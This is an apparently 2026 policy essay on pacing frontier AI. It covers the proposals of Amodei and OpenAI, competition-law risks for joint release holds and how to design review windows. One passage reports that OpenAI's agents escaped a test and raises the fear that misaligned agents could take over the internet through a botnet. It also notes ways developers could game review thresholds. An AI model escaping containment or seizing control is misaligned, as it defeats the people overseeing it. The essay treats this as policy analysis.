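*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition that blamed "intense competitive pressure", appeared in late July and has been signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...".

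The signatories want governments and industry to have the option of slowing down to gain time, and they say the tools for this don't exist. They don't ask anybody to slow down yet. They also don't ask their employers to make an agreement with each other, so the letter binds no company and includes no conditions that would trigger a hold.

The signatories include John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders. Some signatories have reservations about how the idea would work in practice. One wrote in a comment alongside the letter that it "works only if it is done internationally" and that doing it badly could make things worse. At least some signatories are not asking for a stop. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes another signatory, Dean W. Ball, who says that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "much faster than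 even today's rate".

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubted that international coordination had to come first. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with American regulation and expanding from there. It argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. American regulation would slow China only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American models, and that dependence may shrink as Chinese developers catch up.

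### The three-step plan and the endorsements

OpenAI was considering a company-led pause before Amodei published his September essay. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that Altman had talked to staff about possibly coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival labs.

The next day, Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would host embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to do this at once and asked governments to require it of the others. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The steps don't have to happen strictly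 in this order.

The embedded evaluators would make it easier to detect cheating, but the limits would come from the agreement between companies. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in September Amodei suggested two ways to set them. One was to cap the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. The other was to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety and security.

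Amodei's two reasons for acting now were AI's growing role in AI research and the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He saw little sense in slowing down in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he thinks an extra year or two would be very useful now. Coordinated pausing largely avoids his objection to slowing down earlier, because it wouldn't have stopped anyone until a model failed a test.

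The endorsements were quick and short. As Berkowitz recounts, Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis called the direction correct but added that the details "need working through". Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman, in a fuller reply, backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and warned against concentrating AI power in a few hands.

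None of these statements committed a company to hold a model. They were closest to voluntary pausing, but included no agreed test for when to pause. David Sacks noticed this and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

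### The five principles for legislation

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a bill on frontier AI. Companies would assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. Companies would also have to admit embedded evaluators. A waiting period would limit how soon a company could use a new model to improve the next one. To control the pace of frontier development as a whole, he now prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. Parekh explains this choice as a way to reward companies for making models safer.

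The biggest change since June is that the government could block training and internal use as well as release. Parekh calls this power, together with the thresholds, something close to a licence to train. It would cover the stages at which a model could help build its successor, which a rule covering only releases would miss, but it would also give officials a great deal of discretion. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still so poor, but would still give the government this power rather than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

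The waiting period needs less judgement. It would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen, and would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities". Lifland estimates this would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both figures are medians with high uncertainty. They assume the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, so a rule that covered only big improvements would probably cause a shorter delay.

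Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power used for AI research. This gets some support from Gan's model, in which labs that had to spend more on safety also put more into capabilities. But Gan's model doesn't include a threshold that can block an AI model, which is stricter than a spending rule.

Amodei also wants states to be free to go further than federal law. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal bill should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling". Under his proposal, obeying the law wouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with him on much else, supports him on both points. Liability gives drafters a useful extra sanction because it doesn't depend on rivals or a regulator noticing that a company broke its word, although it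 usually applies after the harm has occurred.

The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that labs would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Parekh notes that the essay specifies no role for government and no means of enforcement. Amodei wants an agency that can stop a training run, while OpenAI's proposal depends on the labs keeping an agreement among themselves.

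### Should companies lead?

Companies can act much sooner than legislators. In June, Amodei warned that Congress might take several years, during which AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, but Parekh notes that it would still need the president's signature. Developers could sign contracts with an auditor well before then. They could also withdraw quickly, as Anthropic did when it dropped its own commitment to pause. A notice period longer than the usual gap between releases would prevent a company from quitting just before a launch it didn't want to delay.

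Developers also know more than officials about what their models can do. In the June essay, Amodei acknowledges the old argument that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. But a government can use outside expertise without letting companies make the final decision. It could license private testers and inspect their work. Amodei considers this arrangement, as do Alaga and Schuett.

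Voluntary action can also show legislators whether an idea works. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period, far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) connects the difference to pressure from investors, and Amodei says the period may grow. The earlier game would predict this gap, since a company acting alone bears the whole disadvantage of waiting. Legislators who copied the 14-day period would therefore set the required wait too short.

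Dave Karpf, an academic who writes about technology and politics, makes the most forceful case against letting companies lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei means what he says but thinks the industry can't police itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to have supervisors, and that they matter because it can impose heavy fines. Without that government backing, he expects evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. He also expects an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the company's staff earn to eventually apply for a job there.

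Karpf is right about enforcement, and Amodei mostly agrees with him. Even the September plan called on governments to require evaluators at other companies, and the November principles would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. That weakens the charge that Amodei wants the industry left to regulate itself. But his support for regulation doesn't help much until a law passes, because Anthropic's evaluators still depend on Anthropic's consent.

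Karpf also objects that the proposals favor whichever company is ahead. Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for pacing, and Karpf says Anthropic already runs the tests Amodei wants the government to require. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. Amodei lends the objection some support when he writes that coordination would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which might not appeal to a company in second place.

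How much the leader gains depends on the rule, however. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays in front. A waiting period for models significantly more capable than existing ones affects the leader first, and a company that is behind can use the time to catch up. A drafter who wants rivals to believe that an agreement isn't a trick should probably choose a waiting period of this kind, and should let someone other than the leader decide when it applies.

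Smaller developers have a different complaint. A handful of large companies negotiated the White House arrangements of 2026, and Nolan reported that smaller labs were unhappy about the private rulebook for government review. Labs left out of the agreement may gain customers while the leaders hold back their models, but they could later have to meet thresholds that their biggest competitors wrote, perhaps with tests that only a rich company can afford. Publishing the terms and letting any developer join under them would address much of this complaint. So would applying the tests only to models at the frontier, as Alaga and Schuett propose.

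Until there is a law, separate contracts between each developer and a shared auditor look like the best form available. Under these contracts, someone who isn't selling a model decides whether to hold a release, broken promises are discovered quickly, and a new developer can join without renegotiating the existing contracts. The sanction for breach is still weak, so the contracts should include large penalties and should give way to a legal duty once one exists.

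| Form | What starts a hold | Who it binds | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer's own decision, under public pressure | Nobody | Bad publicity |
| Pausing agreement | A failed test, which the developer reports to its rivals | Companies that sign the contract | Contractual penalty |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor, after a failed test | Companies that sign with the auditor | Damages for breach of contract |
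| Legal duty to pause | A failed test, which the developer reports to a regulator | Frontier developers under the law | Fines |
| Amodei's June proposal | The government, after third-party tests | Developers of models above a computing threshold | The government blocks or reverses the release |
| Amodei's November principles | An agency's decision, or a waiting period for much more capable models | Frontier developers under the law | The government blocks release, internal use or training; liability for harm remains |
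| OpenAI's November proposal | A model reaching an agreed limit before safeguards are ready | Labs that agree to the limits | None named |

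## Keeping the agreement within competition law

When rival companies agree to delay their products, customers wait longer and no company has to worry that another will launch first. Cartels also restrict supply, usually to raise prices. Frontier developers would have a better reason, but competition law (antitrust law in the United States) gives safety less weight than they might expect. An effective safety agreement could still expose everyone who signs it to years of litigation.

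### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025) explains how courts apply it to agreements between competitors in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", without hearing the companies' reasons. Agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output usually fall into this group. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

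A joint hold on releases looks like a restriction on output. The leading case Felstead cites is NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), in which the association that runs American college sport had limited how many football games its members could televise. The Supreme Court noted that judges ordinarily condemn output limits per se. It applied the rule of reason instead because teams can't offer a league without agreeing on some rules, but the association still lost. AI companies would struggle to use this exception, since they already sell models without any agreement. They might do better with another exception Felstead mentions, for arrangements that courts have little experience judging.

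Even under the rule of reason, safety may not work as a defence. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for a particular industry. Courts might be more receptive to a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because AI catastrophes would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the companies.

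One anonymous antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) takes a stricter view, that the engineers' case arguably stops agencies and courts from offsetting harm to competition with any other kind of benefit. If that is right, the companies' lawyers should argue that the agreement makes the products better. Customers may buy more AI if outsiders have tested it, and a court can weigh that claim without deciding whether competition is good for the world. The argument is easier to make for joint testing than for a joint delay.

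The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, even if a federal regulator supports the agreement. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so if a court found that an unlawful delay had cost ten million subscribers $5 each, the companies would owe $150 million. Informal approval from the White House doesn't give immunity, since the Supreme Court rejected that defence from oil companies in 1940.

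### Exchanging information

Exchanging information can make it easier for companies to stop competing, even if they haven't agreed to limit anything. Felstead lists future prices, product strategies, customer data and projected release dates among the sensitive items. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), the Justice Department argued in two court filings early this year that an exchange can violate Section 1 without any agreement on prices. It has also argued that this can be true even when the companies share only aggregated data that nobody can link to a particular competitor.

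ProMarket, a publication about competition policy, has warned that large AI companies could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act by forming an alliance to share security information and best practices, even if their intentions are good.

A review window creates a particular difficulty under competition law, because a company can hardly prove to its rivals that it is holding a model without revealing roughly when it will launch. The obvious solution is for companies to give their dates to an independent tester, which can confirm to the others that everyone is complying without disclosing the dates. Sharing information about a danger raises this problem less, because a rival can usually act on it without knowing prices or launch plans.

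### Four clauses, from safest to riskiest

Suppose a draft agreement contains the following clauses. The assessments apply the cases above and assume that no special protection exists.

1. "Each company will publish its own safety policy." Section 1 requires an agreement, so a company that decides independently to hold a model is fairly safe, even if its rivals then do the same. The risk is that a policy reads like an offer. Anthropic has written that it would expect to pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. If those developers replied in similar terms, a plaintiff could present the exchange as an agreement. The FTC has also treated invitations to collude as unlawful when nobody accepted them.

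2. "The companies will share test results about dangers." This is an agreement, but a court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the benefits are easy to explain. If one company finds that its model can help make a biological weapon, the others can test for the same ability. The clause becomes riskier if the results reveal how good an unreleased product is or when customers will get it. It should therefore define what counts as a danger, exclude commercial information and limit who may read the results.

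3. "Every company will hold every new model for 30 days." Competitors are now agreeing to keep products from customers, which a court could condemn outright. In that case the shortness of the hold wouldn't help them. The word "every" makes things worse, because the clause would delay models that pose no particular danger. The companies would have a better case if the hold were a necessary part of a joint testing programme. It could apply only to models above a stated danger threshold and end as soon as the tests did, with 30 days as the maximum.

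4. "No company will release a model until all the others approve." Here each company can veto its competitors' products, with no time limit and perhaps a commercial reason to refuse. The companies would also have to show each other their unreleased models. It would be very hard to convince a court that safety requires rivals, rather than an independent tester, to make this decision.

Felstead ranks the four versions of coordinated pausing similarly. Voluntary pausing raises little concern, and a legal duty to pause raises none, because a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with anyone. A pausing agreement between developers could be condemned outright. Separate contracts with a mutual auditor are easier to defend, especially if the tests are objective and leave little room for discretion. They still carry legal risk, because one company's failed test stops another company's product.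 Courts can also treat separate contracts as a single agreement between rivals if each company signs because it knows the others will.

Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective also create a legal problem, because they prove that the companies agreed to it. A promise that other companies can verify, with a penalty for breaking it, is good evidence of a contract.

A drafter can reduce this risk by removing the obligation to pause when another developer's model fails. Each developer would promise the auditor only that it will hold its own model until that model passes. This would be somewhat less safe, since a rival could continue with a similar model until its own test. But the remaining obligation looks much more like quality control than a cartel, and the auditor could still warn the other developers about the danger.

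### Standards and joint research

A standards body could publish tests that a frontier model should pass before release and leave each company to decide whether to follow them. This approach has worked for many other products, and one of the Chamber's experts thinks it may be enough for AI safety under existing law. Another expert notes that industries have a long history of using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting to vote down plastic conduit. An AI standards body should have independent experts, publish its reasons and prevent the largest developers from controlling the vote.

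In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives standards bodies some protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a body's standards activities. If the body notifies the Justice Department and the FTC, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, which would be $50 million in the earlier example. The Act protects the body but not the companies that take part, so they can't use it to shelter a private deal about release dates.

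The same Act protects joint research and testing by companies that have a contract. Felstead thinks it would cover rivals that design red-teaming methods together or exchange technical benchmarks. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a participant's products, so an agreement to hold releases probably falls outside it. Felstead suggests amending the Act to allow pauses in response to a specific danger, through a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review.

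Another limitation, according to the law and policy publication Just Security, is that the notification procedure will generally be unavailable because formal contracts often don't suit fast-moving AI research. That matters more for an urgent exchange between two research teams than for a negotiated review window, which would need a written contract anyway.

### Asking the authorities first

Companies can describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department normally replies that it doesn't intend to sue, that it declines to state its intentions, or that it will sue. The FTC gives advisory opinions through a similar procedure. Since the answer depends on the details, the companies should submit the actual clauses, including those on what triggers a hold, who ends it and what information rivals share.

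A favourable letter only describes the department's present intentions. The department can change its mind, and the letter doesn't stop a state or a subscriber from suing. Felstead suspected in 2025 that companies hadn't asked for one because a refusal to answer could leave them worse off. These procedures also often take months, according to Just Security, though the authorities can speed them up. During the Covid-19 pandemic, both agencies promised to answer requests about public health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

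General guidance would help companies that don't want to submit a particular plan. The agencies had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors from 2000 until they withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines included safety zones for collaborators with no more than 20% of a market, and for research projects with at least three independent competitors. An agreement between all the frontier developers would fall outside both zones, but companies could at least learn from the guidelines how the agencies would assess it.

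In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for explicit safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center asked the agencies to ordinarily apply the rule of reason to safety testing and standards. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) proposed restoring an old safe harbour for information sharing and expanding it to cover more data that is aggregated, anonymised or delayed. Delayed data is of little use for warning a rival about a dangerous model, though it is fine for studying trends.

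Felstead wants the guidance to explain when a pause qualifies for the rule of reason. This would help a drafter more than a general statement in favour of safety, because companies can already collaborate on most testing with modest legal risk. Courts wouldn't have to follow the guidance, though they might find it persuasive.

### The Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers much stronger protection. If the President finds a direct threat to national defence, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an AI model that can hack power grids would be a plausible reason to use Section 708.

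The sponsoring official must certify that the agreement is necessary, and the Attorney General must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose. Federal officials then supervise the work, and participants have a defence against civil and criminal antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. An agreement can last up to five years. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

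This route fits a joint hold better than the research Act does, because it can cover limits on supply. It also needs no new law. But it depends entirely on the President and the Attorney General, who could refuse to start the process or withdraw their support later. Companies would remain free not to join.

### Bills to create an exemption

In 2025 the Law Reform Institute, a non-profit, drafted an exemption for sharing information about frontier model risks. It modelled the exemption on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. The versions that reached Congress in 2026 also cover delays.

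The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced on 23 July, would exempt two kinds of cooperation from competition law. Companies could share information about defined security risks, including weapons, attacks on infrastructure, loss of control, dangerous self-improvement and theft by foreign adversaries. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, use or training of AI to reduce those risks. Before delaying anything, they would have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but wouldn't need its permission.

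If sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and had practically no other purpose. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop them by showing that their plan would probably increase overall risk. The notices would stay secret, which would protect sensitive details but make it hard for customers or smaller competitors to learn of a hold.

Of the four clauses above, only the exchange of test results would clearly benefit. The blanket 30-day hold would be hard to justify because the companies must name a specific risk, and the hold covers every new model. A hold only on models that pass a hacking threshold would be much easier to justify. The mutual veto would fail if a company couldn't show that it had ignored its commercial interests when it blocked a rival.

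The bill's list of forbidden conduct, such as price-fixing and dividing markets, expressly applies only to information sharing, not to release delays. The requirement that a delay be solely for safety should rule out a price-fixing deal disguised as one, but extending the list to delays would be simple and would answer an obvious objection.

Representative Bob Latta's earlier proposal, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is similar but requires notice to the FTC as well. It exempts the exchange of information or assistance for coordinating a delay, while the Senate bill expressly exempts the agreement to delay. The Senate wording is therefore better for a company planning a binding hold.

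The sponsors presented their bill mainly as protection against Chinese espionage. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) quotes support from Google and a wide range of policy groups but doesn't mention delayed releases. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. By then, Amodei's call for pacing had made the subject much more controversial.

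A law requiring holds would avoid most of these difficulties. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. Companies would still have to be careful about any private agreement that went beyond what the law required.

### Article 101 in the European Union

An American exemption wouldn't protect companies from European law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, including agreements to limit production or technical development. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaner emissions technology, although the companies hadn't fixed prices.

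Article 101(3) allows an agreement that improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and doesn't eliminate it. The companies have to prove that their agreement meets all these conditions. They could reasonably argue that a narrow hold for testing is necessary, but their argument for a blanket hold would be weak. The EU's block exemption for joint research generally doesn't cover agreements to limit output. Companies with a new legal question can ask the Commission for informal guidance, and a drafter who wants all the major developers to sign should do so alongside any request for guidance in the US.

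### Is the legal risk an excuse?

Officials in Washington have been hostile to a broad exemption. Three days after Amodei's September essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He worried that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows that the administration later took a similar position, after companies approached Congress and federal regulators.

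Some critics think the companies are using the law as an excuse. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Even Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, who supports the Senate bill, said the bill would make companies "lose the excuse for staying silent". Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues more mildly that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance or a prompt business review.

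The critics have a good case on testing and information sharing. Felstead thinks that most such collaboration would probably survive the rule of reason, and that agencies don't open expensive investigations merely because rivals work together. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without an exemption. They used only public models, which the International Center for Law & Economics cites as a possible sign that antitrust worries limit deeper work. But companies also have trade secrets to protect, so the example doesn't show how much the law held them back.

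The worry is more reasonable for a joint hold. Felstead replies to the critics that a company's lawyers have to consider the cost of being sued as well as the chance of losing. There was already a lawsuit by 21 September, nine days after the leaders of the four companies endorsed pacing. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported the claim that they had coordinated to slow development, potentially harming paid subscribers. The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, because the endorsements committed nobody to a hold. An agreement would be much easier to prove if the companies had signed a contract with a 30-day hold.

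Companies accused of using competition law as an excuse could submit a narrow agreement to the Justice Department for business review and publish the request. If the department objected, they would have evidence that the law is an obstacle. Meanwhile, none of them needs an exemption to delay releasing its own models or to publish its findings.

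## Setting the review window: which models, how long, counted from when

A hold is easiest to defend in court if it covers only dangerous models and ends when the tests do. The agreement therefore has to define which models are dangerous enough to be held, how long testers may take, and which event the developer counts back from. The choice of event gets the least attention, but it determines whether a 30-day window protects everyone or only the last group to get the model.

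### Executive Order 14409

The White House was ready to sign a draft of the order in late May 2026 and had invited AI executives, but it abruptly postponed the signing, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Morrison Foerster attributes the delay to worries about American competitiveness. The draft reportedly had a 90-day window, while the order Trump signed on 2 June allows "up to 30 days". Lennett describes the two as otherwise nearly identical.

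Under the text that the White House published, national security officials develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold on it. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials. If the model crosses it, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order says that none of this authorises mandatory licensing or government clearance of new models. It gave officials 60 days to work out the details in a voluntary framework.

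The words "up to" make 30 days a maximum. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could stay within its terms by giving the government access to a model for one afternoon. It also doesn't specify what happens if the tests overrun or find something alarming.

### Which models

One way to define the models is by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump later revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. A model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes

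6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations,

which is just under Biden's line. With 17 trillion tokens it would be just over.

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, and an auditor can check it afterwards. But the developer can stay under the threshold, for example by training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, or by letting a model reason for longer each time a customer uses it. The threshold also goes out of date. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today will take 5 × 10^25 in two years, and will no longer require review despite being just as dangerous.

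LawAI, a legal research institute, told a California working group that compute thresholds make an excellent first filter and that capability tests are a promising complement. It suggested judging any definition partly by how well it tracks risk and how hard it is to evade.

The 2026 order uses measured capability, which is closer to the worry but noisier. Suppose a benchmark has 100 hacking tasks, and a model is covered if it solves at least 50. A model that solves 55% on average has about a 13% chance of scoring below 50. If its developer can submit three snapshots and rely on the lowest score, the chance of avoiding coverage rises to about 35%, assuming the runs are independent. An agreement should therefore count the highest score. It should also let the testers choose the software tools the model can use, since a model with poor tools looks weaker than it is.

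Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder to train a model to score just below the threshold, but it also leaves developers unsure which models are covered. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a LessWrong forum post, points out that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, so researchers won't know whether the order covers what they are training. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review.

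The NSA's role is another weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, while leaving the final decision to the government. The paper acknowledges this would take extra time.

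Over time, a fixed capability threshold has the opposite problem to a compute threshold. As models improve, more of them cross it, until it covers releases that add little to what attackers can already download. A threshold set at the "state of the art" moves with the frontier but could miss a dangerous model that ranks second. The order's benchmark also measures only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses wouldn't qualify.

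Letting companies judge for themselves which models need review is the method that adapts fastest. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview without needing a threshold. But company judgement is also the easiest method to game, because a company with a launch date can conclude that its model isn't dangerous enough to need review. The American arrangement depends on this judgement more than it seems to, because the order doesn't require developers to ask the NSA about a model.

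Combining compute and capability criteria would probably work best. Any model above a published compute level, or clearly better than the developer's last reviewed model on public tests, would get a few days of capability testing. Only models that crossed the capability threshold would stay on hold for the full window. Companies could volunteer other models for review but couldn't exempt any that met the criteria.

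### How long

In a few days, testers can run automated benchmarks and try attacks that worked on earlier models. In a few weeks, experts can look for new attacks, build tools that bring out a model's full ability and investigate odd results. Studies with people, such as those testing whether novices do better at laboratory tasks with a model's help, usually take months. Retraining a model to fix a deep flaw can also take months. These are rough estimates, because a large team with plenty of computing power will finish sooner.

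A 30-day window is probably long enough to find many serious problems, but it may not be long enough to fix them. Suppose testers spend 3 days setting up secure access, 5 on automated tests and 12 on expert attacks. If the experts find a serious flaw on day 20, the developer has 10 days left to fix it and have the testers check the fix. In June 2026, Fable 5 was offline for 19 days while Anthropic dealt with a single jailbreak, although talks with the government may have taken up some of that time.

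Much of the order is about defending government computers, and agencies could spend a 30-day review finding and patching holes in their own systems before anyone else gets the model. The right length for that purpose depends on how fast agencies can patch. The LessWrong post asks what intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer, which is a fair question if the aim is to change the model.

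In a 90-day review window, testers could complete some of the slower studies. But 90 days is nearly four weeks longer than the time between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and its public release of a similar model. A company that expects to lose its lead during the review has a strong reason to withdraw from the agreement.

An agreement could set a minimum review period of 14 days and a normal maximum of 30, with an extension only if testers describe a specific problem in writing. A slow office then couldn't delay a harmless model beyond 30 days, and testers who had found something serious could get more time.

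### Counted from when

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that the order counts the review window back from a model's release to trusted partners, so the government sees the model before any of them. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that, even before the order, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add 70 organisations to the 50 that already had Mythos Preview. The White House cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

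To compare the starting points, suppose a developer's staff start using a model called Heron on 1 March 2027, trusted partners get it on 12 April, and general release is on 7 June. Outside testers get access 30 days before whichever event the agreement names and keep it until general release.

| The 30 days count back from | Testing starts | Days tested before staff use | Days tested before partner access | Days tested before general release |
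|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | 30 January | 30 | 72 | 128 |
| Trusted-partner access | 13 March | 0 | 30 | 86 |
| General release | 8 May | 0 | 0 | 30 |

If testers lose access after 30 days, they get only 30 days of testing whichever rule applies. The starting point determines who is already using Heron when testers start. If the developer counts back from general release, staff have had the model for 68 days when testing begins, and partners have had it for 26.

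Counting back from internal deployment can cause the most delay. The table assumes a version of Heron was ready to test on 30 January. If the first usable version appeared on 1 March, staff would have to wait until 31 March to use it. The other two starting points needn't delay anything, because the testing fits into gaps already in the schedule.

That may not be true of the American framework. Nolan reports that submitted models are to stay in high-security environments, and quotes an Axios report that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If that reading is right, Heron's engineers would lose some or all of their access from 13 March to 12 April, which would slow work on its successor as well. Critics of ordinary review windows might welcome this, but it could hurt the company much more than a late launch.

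The administration also reportedly wants models as close to launch-ready as possible, not early snapshots. That is hard to provide in a window before partner access, because the safeguards for the public version may not exist yet. Suppose Heron's developer finishes its public classifiers on 24 May. Testers who left on 12 April would never see them, while testers who stayed until general release would have 14 days to try to break them. A good agreement would probably include a full window before partner access and a shorter one, perhaps 10 days, for testing the finished safeguards.

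The agreement should also say exactly which event the window is counted from. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the order has no criteria for who can be a trusted partner, and wants the government to publish some. Without them, it isn't clear whether letting one large customer try Heron in March counts as a release. Defining release as "first access by anyone other than staff and safety testers" would be clearer. If testers weren't excepted, a developer that invited them in early would be breaking the agreement.

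Some descriptions of the framework are unclear on this point. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) refers to access up to 30 days before release, without specifying which release. For Heron, the two possible readings differ by 56 days.

### Updates and cheaper versions

The order doesn't mention updates or variants. If every update restarted a 30-day clock, a developer that updated its model every three weeks would never complete a review. If updates never restarted the clock, a developer could submit a weak version and improve it after approval.

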